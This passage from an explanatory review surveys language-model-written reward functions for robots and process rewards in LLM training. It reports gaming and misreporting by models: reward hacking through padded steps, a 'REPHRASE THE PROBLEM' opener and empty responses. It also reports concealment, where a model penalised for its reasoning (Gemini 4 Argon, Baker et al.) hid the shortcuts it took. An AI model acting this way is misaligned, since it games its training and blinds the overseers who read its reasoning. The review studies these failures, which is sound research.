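Q reflects the best results on that branch so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the fork, and n is the number of visits to the branch. After 20 visits to a fork, the square root is about 2.5 for a branch with one visit and 0.8 for a branch with ten, so the search returns to rarely visited branches. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how well the reward will work, which helps early on when every agent scores near zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

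The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change its terms, change their weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the sequence of earlier revisions, or write a deliberately different reward.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles. As the Explorer, it proposes unfamiliar reward terms. As the Guardian, it makes cautious changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term that dominates the others. As the Evolver, it combines two good rewards. All three roles draw on the five best rewards found so far in the search. Each round produces 16 rewards. The Explorer writes most of them in early rounds, and the other two roles write a larger share in later rounds.

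Both studies report large gains over Eureka and REvolve, an earlier method that maintains a population of rewards and combines them. They measure performance on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent trained on the sparse reward and 1 is the score of an agent trained on an expert's reward. One task, opening a cabinet, has a large effect on the averages.

| Method | RF-Agent's test | Without the cabinet | R2E's test | Without the cabinet |
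|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | – | – | 2.49 | 1.36 |

On the cabinet task in RF-Agent's test, the expert's reward scored 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04. Dividing by such a small difference turns RF-Agent's raw score of 0.79 into nearly 11 times the expert's improvement. The newer methods still lead when the cabinet task is excluded, but by much less.

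RF-Agent's advantage was clearer on harder tasks that need two robot hands, where each method could try 512 rewards. On some of these tasks, such as stacking blocks, RF-Agent matched the success rate of the expert rewards, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half that rate. Trying 512 rewards required more than six times as many training runs as a default Eureka search. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reduce the need for repeated training.

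In each of these studies, the new method won. *A Bird's-Eye View* tests six published methods more neutrally, though not R2E or EvoNav. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and all agents on a given benchmark trained with the same algorithm. The 21 tasks ranged from pushing objects to helping a patient eat. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards, or 40 training runs, except with CARD, which writes one reward at a time and trained only four agents.

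REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and came second in the fourth, which used humanoid robots. Apart from REvolve, no method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error, so tree search had no clear advantage at this budget over Eureka's simple rule of keeping the best reward. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than you would expect from a tenfold cut in training.

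Every method had the same budget, which was smaller than several of them normally use. Eureka and REvolve generate 16 rewards per round by default, and RF-Agent runs for 11 rounds. A small budget probably hurts tree search most, because choosing between branches matters only once the tree has several good ones.

The study also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
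- giving the model a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the search

A new method, ERA-S, makes five simple changes to RDA, one of the six published methods, and scores agents with the benchmark's own measure. It ranked first overall, clearly ahead of REvolve, and stayed first when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

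With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether the language model wrote all the rewards at once or over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once did worst, so the training record seems to help when the first batch falls short. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, which AutoRL does without a language model.

### EvoNav: cheap tests before full training

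*EvoNav* applies language models to a robot crossing a crowd, where fully training one agent takes 10 million steps. To use fewer of these runs, it improves the rewards with cheaper tests first:

1. **Ranking recorded trips.** The model writes eight rewards, starting from a simple example. A program tests them on 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten different trips by the robot. At every moment, it ranks the ten trips by fixed rules, which put success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. It ranks them again by the reward they have collected so far. A reward's score is the average correlation between the two rankings. The model uses these scores to write new rewards, for ten generations.
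2. **Short training.** Each of the eight rewards trains a small agent for 8,000 steps. The model sees the agent's success rate, travel time, path length and closeness to people, and revises the reward. This happens 16 times.
3. **Full training.** The rewards train full-sized agents for 10 million steps each, in three rounds, with more revisions between rounds.

The ranking test resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but it uses fixed rules instead of an expert's judgement. It takes minutes of ordinary computing per generation. The 128 short training runs total about a million steps, a tenth of one full run.

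According to the paper's text, only a small subset of rewards gets full training, but in its pseudocode all eight do in each of the three rounds. The total is 24 full runs, compared with up to 80 for Eureka. If the pseudocode is accurate, the low-compute tests improve the eight rewards before full training but don't reduce how many get it.

The table shows results in a simulated 12 by 12 metre space with up to 20 people, who vary in speed and sometimes change their destinations. The agents in the four rows have the same design and training procedure but different rewards.

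| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's reward cut collisions by more than 40% compared with the hand-written one, but the robot spent almost twice as much time in paths that people were about to take. When people kept to fixed destinations, success rose only from 94.0% to 95.6%, and time in their paths nearly tripled, from 3.1% to 8.9%. The simulated people ignore the robot, so stepping into someone's path has no consequence for the robot unless they collide. People in a real corridor might find this robot less considerate than one using the hand-written reward.

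Most of the gain in success came before full training. Rewards from the ranking stage alone led to 90.1% success, and the short training runs raised this to 92.9%. Full training added only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but increased timeouts from 1.4% to 2.3%, so some robots that would have hit someone ran out of time instead.

EvoNav reports using 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 hours for CARD. Including the language model, EvoNav cost $4.81 in total, 73% less than CARD's $18.02. The paper makes no such comparison with Eureka. If the 9.2 hours cover all 24 full runs, each run averaged 23 minutes, at about 7,200 steps a second. That is fast for a crowd simulation with a learning agent, so the 9.2 hours may leave out some of the runs.

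The savings depend on whether rewards that do well in the low-compute tests also do well after full training. As evidence, EvoNav reports that performance scores have a similar spread at each stage, but this is weak evidence because two stages can have the same spread and still rank the rewards differently.

The human-written example reward used to start the search contains a specification error. The accompanying description suggests a term for closeness to the goal, but the published code rewards the robot at each step for its distance from its starting point, minus the length of its last move. A robot standing still 5 metres from the start receives 10 per step, as much as it receives for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The robot therefore maximises its reward by moving away from the start and never reaching the goal. The language model had ten generations of ranking scores to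 help it replace this term before any training began.

### Errors in generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the errors in rewards that a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for grid worlds such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common kinds of error and a rarer one.

- **Too much reward for small steps.** One reward paid 0.02 for every move forward. The agent walked in circles collecting it and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.
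- **Misreading the environment.** Some rewards confused the numbers that stand for actions, or used information that the environment does not provide.
- **Too little reward.** A few rewards paid so little for progress that they barely affected learning, although this was hard to distinguish from ordinary training problems.

The repair method trains an agent for 500 episodes and looks for warning signs. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the agent is probably collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. The language model receives this diagnosis, the results and a list of common mistakes, and revises its code up to three times. A new agent then trains on the final reward function for 3,000 episodes.

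In one DoorKey search, the model's first reward function gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key before opening the door, much like the grasping reward that kept the Lego robot holding its brick. The success rate in the short test was 29%. It rose to 67% after the model removed this reward and added one for new progress across the room, and a second revision raised it to 78%. The agent trained on the final reward function succeeded in 99% of episodes.

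The table gives average success rates over ten searches.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After repair | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair improved on the first attempt in all five tasks. On the last two, however, agents did better with no shaping at all.

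The diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. When the model received the results without the diagnosis or the list of common mistakes, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the model had the list and a full description of the environment from the start.

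| Model | DoorKey, first attempt | After repair | KeyCorridor, first attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

With better instructions, the first attempts improved so much that none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every reward that reached training used the environment's actions and information correctly, so the misreadings seem to have come mostly from incomplete instructions. A small population search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did about as well as diagnosis.

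Diagnosis can also damage a good reward. Two simulated running tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the agent ran. Every test therefore triggered the warning about collecting rewards without finishing, and the model removed terms that were working. On one of these tasks, agents scored 525 after the repairs, compared with 882 for agents given the environment's own reward and the same total number of episodes.

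Rewards written by the same language model can lead to very different success rates. On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained five agents on each of five generated rewards and attributed about 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. When a reward was bad, asking the model for a new one would often have helped, but training another agent on the same reward rarely would have. Model calls for the entire stricter test cost an estimated $9.49, so most of the expense of trying another reward comes from training.

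### Asking a model only for a potential

A language model that writes the whole reward function can change which behaviour is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by using a model only to build a potential function. Under the theorem on potentials, the model's mistakes can slow the agent's learning but cannot make the wrong policy optimal.

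Their method shows a vision-language model two images of the robot at work, along with a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to it. A neural network learns a score r for each image from these answers, on the assumption that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The method then maps each score to a value between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the state's potential, with zero for final states. Because the potential stays below the goal reward of 1, the total reward for reaching the goal is still positive. The potential changes as the agent explores and the model compares new images, so the method recomputes the stored shaping rewards to use the same version of the potential for the states before and after each move.

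Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics processor. On four tasks with a simulated arm at a table, the models' accuracy was between 48% and 59%, where guessing would give about 50%. One model preferred the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whichever image came second. Accuracy was higher in a simulated kitchen, at 60% to 75%.

Even so, the potentials sped up learning in all five tasks where accuracy was above chance. In the button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59%, agents learned faster than with the hand-written dense reward. In the two tasks where accuracy was at chance, the potentials helped slightly at most. An older method, which adds the learned score directly to the task reward instead of using it as a potential, did about as well on two of the five tasks. On the other three, it interfered with learning and could leave agents with poor policies.

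To test the guarantee, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Learning speed began to improve clearly at about 60% accuracy. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered agents away from the goal, and they did worse at first than agents with only the sparse reward. They still learned the task and eventually overtook the sparse-reward agents, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

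The method needs a sparse reward that is already correct. For example, a program must still detect that the microwave door is open, and the sparse reward must also include any preference for opening it gently.

### What people still supply

Eureka, RF-Agent and R2E use a fitness measure that people wrote, such as the success rate or running speed, to choose among rewards. Such a measure is much easier to write for opening a door than for driving considerately, so several methods replace it with preferences from people or models.

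REvolve originally had people compare videos of trained agents, and their choices gave each reward function a chess-style rating. The studies above all used an automatic version that replaces these comparisons with a measured score, so REvolve's strong result at equal compute is evidence for its search method, not for using human preferences.

Other methods use a model to evaluate the agents. RDA divides the task into steps and has a vision-language model score images of the agent on each one. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, use language models to generate performance measures from a written description of the robot and its task. They report agents as good as Eureka's or better. They also found that the average reward function fails, so users have to run the search several times and pick the best result,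 relying on the generated measures if they have no trusted one.

The best-controlled evidence on replacing the fitness measure comes from two methods in *A Bird's-Eye View* that differ in only one setting. ERA-S chooses rewards using the benchmark's measure, while ERA-U uses a vision-language model's judgement of how fully the agent completed the task. ERA-S ranked first. ERA-U ranked second, ahead of the six published methods, though its lead over REvolve was not clear. Model judgement can therefore replace much of what the measure does, at least when the outcome is easy to see.

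This approach works less well when images don't show the outcome. RDA's results were inconsistent on tasks such as bringing a tool into contact with a patient, where success depends partly on force. People who rated the same clips also struggled. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for simple table-top tasks, but only 0.36 for patient-assistance tasks and 0.26 for humanoid tasks.

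The model judge was also least accurate on agents with high benchmark scores, where its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for people. The ranking therefore becomes less reliable as a search gets closer to a good reward. A wrong answer also does more harm here than in Müller and Kudenko's method, because no theorem limits the harm from choosing the wrong one of two complete rewards.

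People also have to provide a simulator, because a search like this would take far too long on a physical robot. The simulator limits what the search can find. In EvoNav, for instance, the simulated crowd doesn't react to the robot, so no reward can teach the robot how real people would react.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, one robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The two human raters also found that some camera angles hid the outcome the model was supposed to judge, so the researchers had to film those attempts again.

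The raters agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). A designer who wants the search to favour natural movement would first have to decide whose judgement of naturalness to use.

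## Step-by-step rewards in the training of language models

A language model can also be the agent that learns from a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Normally, the reward is zero until the response ends and the discount factor is 1.

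The designer has the same choice as with the doorway robot. An *outcome reward* depends only on the result, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. A *process reward* also scores the model's intermediate steps, such as a line of reasoning, a call to a search engine or a turn in a conversation.

Long tasks make outcome rewards sparse, just as a long chain of moves did for the robot. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes about 60% of ten-step tasks but only about 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

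### Process reward models and their labels

A *process reward model* is a model, usually another language model, trained to score each step of a response. An outcome reward model scores only the response as a whole. For maths problems, a step is often one line of the solution.

The scoring model learns from labelled steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark individual reasoning steps as correct or not by hand. Later work still uses the resulting dataset, PRM800K.

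The automatic alternative to human labelling needs only problems with known answers. A program cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model finish it many times, and records the share of completions that reach the right answer. If 9 of 20 completions succeed before a step and 13 of 20 after it, the estimated chance of success has risen from 45% to 65%. With 20 completions and a true chance near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true gain could easily be half the apparent 20 points or less. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones.

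They also require a lot of computation. For *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 300,000 labelled partial solutions for each model they wanted to improve. At 20 completions each, that is about 6 million per model.

### Paying for progress

Before the work of Setlur and colleagues, automatically labelled process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only one or two percentage points in reinforcement learning. They argued that these rewards measured the wrong quantity, and instead rewarded each step for how much it changed the chance of success. The step above would receive 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, and a step that only restates the question would receive nothing.

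The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover*, and it has to differ from the model being trained. A standard policy gradient method already compares the success that follows a step with the average success from the point before it. If the prover is the model being trained, the progress reward repeats this comparison and changes only the size of the update.

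A prover that is too strong is no better, because it can recover from almost any mistake. One way to strengthen a prover is to give it K attempts and count it as successful if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With four attempts, a step that raises p from 0.01 to 0.02 earns a reward of 0.038, nearly four times as much as with one. A step that raises p from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.18 with four attempts but about 0.00001 with 32.

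Setlur and colleagues trained two language models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on competition maths problems. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over an outcome reward model alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The best prover for both models was the smaller model as it was before reinforcement learning.

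#### How far this is potential-based shaping

The prover's chance of success works like a potential, and progress is the change in it. Over a whole response, these changes telescope. If the prover starts with a 40% chance, the total is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a correct answer and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for a wrong one, whatever the steps in between. The two totals always differ by 1, so adding them to the outcome reward could not change which responses are best.

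But the method does not use the total. The update for a step depends on

Q(s, a) + αA(s, a)

where Q is the chance that the model in training goes on to succeed, A is the prover's progress at this step alone, and α is a weight. Progress at later steps does not count towards the update. If it did, the terms would cancel, and the average update would point in the same direction as with outcome rewards. The progress reward can therefore steer the model because it departs from the potential form, but it also loses the guarantee of policy invariance.

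Suppose the model in training succeeds 60% of the time after step X and 50% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after X and 30% after Y. With α = 5, the value that worked best for the smaller model, Y scores 5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4 higher than X. The update therefore favours Y, even though the model succeeds less often after it. Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps when it separates good steps from bad ones and does not rank steps too differently from the model in training. They leave open how to keep choosing a good prover as the model changes.

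They also tried rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance. The model learned to begin every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step achieves nothing, but it earned a positive reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. Marklund and colleagues analysed this error, in which the designer rewards the agent for being in a promising state.

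#### What the saving leaves out

The sixfold saving counts only samples from the reinforcement learning run. For the smaller model, that run lasted 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 responses if the batch size counts responses. Labelling took nearly 19 times as many completions, although these were shorter because they started partway through a solution.

Progress rewards probably took more computing than outcome rewards for a single run. A laboratory could offset the extra computing by using one scoring model for many runs. The experiment does not show whether outcome-only training would have closed the 7-point gap with the same total computing.

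### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model that it released in January 2025, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons DeepSeek gave:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
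- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the model exploits specification errors in the reward. Retraining the scoring model also complicates the whole procedure.

The first version, R1-Zero, instead learned from simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

The third objection applies to learned rewards in general. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem with a model that scored responses for helpfulness. Training raised the score while performance on complex reasoning got worse. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution is harder to exploit, but it works only when a solution is known.

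DeepSeek's experience is evidence that process rewards were not worth the effort for one team at one time. It does not show whether the problem was the scoring model or the way its scores were used.

### Summed scores and the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the way reinforcement learning adds up step scores. Suppose a process reward model scores every correct step 0.9 and every mistake 0.1. The table compares three solutions to the same problem, and its last column gives the total progress reward, assuming the prover starts with a 40% chance of success.

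| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, four steps with one mistake | 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, with six harmless steps added | 8.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The harmless steps might restate the question or note that 2 + 2 = 4. Each is correct and scores 0.9, so the padded wrong solution gets more than twice the reward of the correct one. The model gains reward from padding much as the bicycle agent did from riding in circles. Padding does not raise the lowest step score or the total progress.

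Cheng and colleagues therefore use the lowest score as the return. Every step up to the worst one receives that score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they multiply each score by a weight that rises steeply as the score falls. With their settings, the mistake in the four-step solution above gets 99.9% of the weight.

They trained three small language models on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed scores, training collapsed by the 25th update, and adding true answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. The model learned to write steps that looked like thinking without solving the problem. When the lowest score was used instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

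| Starting model | Before training | True answers only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on true answers, and combining the two worked better. The most striking result, 53.3% for the combination, depends heavily on one set of 40 problems, of which the combination solved 33 and training on true answers solved 24. Without that set, the combination's lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. For the other two models, the lead is about 3.5 points even without that set.

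Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with true answers in about 30% as many updates. The reduction in computation was smaller because each update also required running a scoring model with 7 billion parameters, which had been trained on human labels.

Taking the minimum also has a weakness. An extra step can lower the score but never raise it, so the method favors very short responses. After about 270 updates with step scores alone, the model began to give empty responses or write things like "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which judges each step without information about whether more steps follow, and so gives a polite phrase a high score. They saw reward hacking in every run that relied only on step scores, and found that using true answers for a tenth of the problems greatly reduced it.

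### A penalty on written reasoning

Unlike a robot's intermediate movements, a language model's written reasoning also helps people check what the model is doing. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning can make it less informative.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

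A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with reward hacking, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A designer who watched only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working.

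In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not hold in larger runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

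Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier work by Baker and colleagues, in which light pressure on the reasoning could improve performance, but strong penalties led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text. An outcome reward puts less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning because it does not score the reasoning directly.

### Rewards for turns and tool calls

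Language models that act as agents work through many turns, and each turn may include a tool call. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle airline customers. The outcome reward was 1 if the booking database ended in the right state and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then added rewards for each turn, choosing the values by intuition. A tool call that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1, looking something up earned 0.3, and any other change to the database earned 0.1. Errors and repeated calls received small penalties. The percentages in the table are success rates on new tasks.

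| Training | Model with 30 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Outcome reward | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Intuitive turn rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

With the intuitive rewards, both agents did worse than before training. One of these rewards was for looking up a booking, but lookups were as common in failed conversations as in successful ones, so rewarding them gave the agent no useful guidance. The calibrated version set each reward according to how strongly that type of turn was associated with success. An exact match still earned 1, any other change to the database earned −0.1, and a lookup earned nothing.

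Intuitive rewards do less harm than the table suggests. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the larger model's 14-point gap to a different learning rate, which leaves about 4 points for the rewards. Another outcome-only run also scored 54%, with a different algorithm and 480 updates instead of 60.

The gain from calibration is also uncertain. Each test consisted of 200 simulated conversations, so the larger model's lead of 1.5 points amounts to three conversations. The smaller model's 66.7% is the top of a range that starts at 59.1%, and that run had 180 updates, while the outcome-reward run had 60. This experiment therefore shows no clear gain over outcome rewards at equal compute. Unlike the outcome reward, calibration also requires a reference list of correct tool calls for every training task.

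#### Potentials for agents

Other researchers have adapted potential-based shaping to agents. In the airline task, a potential could count how many of the necessary bookings the agent has already looked up, so repeating a lookup would earn nothing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on the whole conversation so far, under the usual conditions on the discount factor and the final potential.

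*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves policy invariance for its own setting. But in its experiments, every potential is zero and the agent learns only from the quality of the final result.

Some methods use the form of potential-based shaping without meeting all its conditions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential. The differences in potential between steps add up to the score of the finished response, which is not zero. The paper presents a proof of policy invariance, but a bonus of this kind favors some correct responses over others that the task reward treats as equal. The designer may want this new preference.

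*SHAPE* (2026) rewards segments of reasoning for gains in potential, with a discount that depends on segment length. It reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. The discount is probably part of the reason the responses are shorter, and the invariance theorem would cover it only if the task reward used the same discount.

### Which tasks need step rewards

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the usual argument for denser signals, that credit assignment gets harder as interactions get longer. *SHAPE* adds that outcome rewards can lead to inefficient exploration and needlessly long reasoning. However, R1-Zero learned to reason without any process reward, and the larger airline agent gained ten points from the outcome reward alone.

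These results concern tasks that the models could already complete fairly often. Many training methods, like the one for the puzzle-solving video model, learn only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group and the 95% step accuracy assumed earlier, 98% of groups contain both on a ten-step task, but fewer than 5% do on a 100-step task. A model may therefore need no step rewards on a task where it starts with a reasonable success rate, but it may barely learn without them on a much longer task.

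Yang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are harder to exploit because each term added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. Outcome rewards also leave room for solutions that the designer did not foresee. But a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, or cheat the check. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

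*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents exploited flaws in their tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mostly from examples, did so 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, which starts from the same base model, did so 13.9% of the time. All of their training after the base model differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to outcome rewards alone. R1-Zero's rate does show that a model trained without process rewards can still hack often.

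Several methods derive step rewards from the final outcome. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares ways to divide a conversation's final reward among its turns, including random shares and shares chosen by a language model. Because the shares add up to 1, extra turns cannot increase the total, which removes the incentive to pad the conversation. But if every attempt at a long task fails and earns zero, there is no reward to divide.
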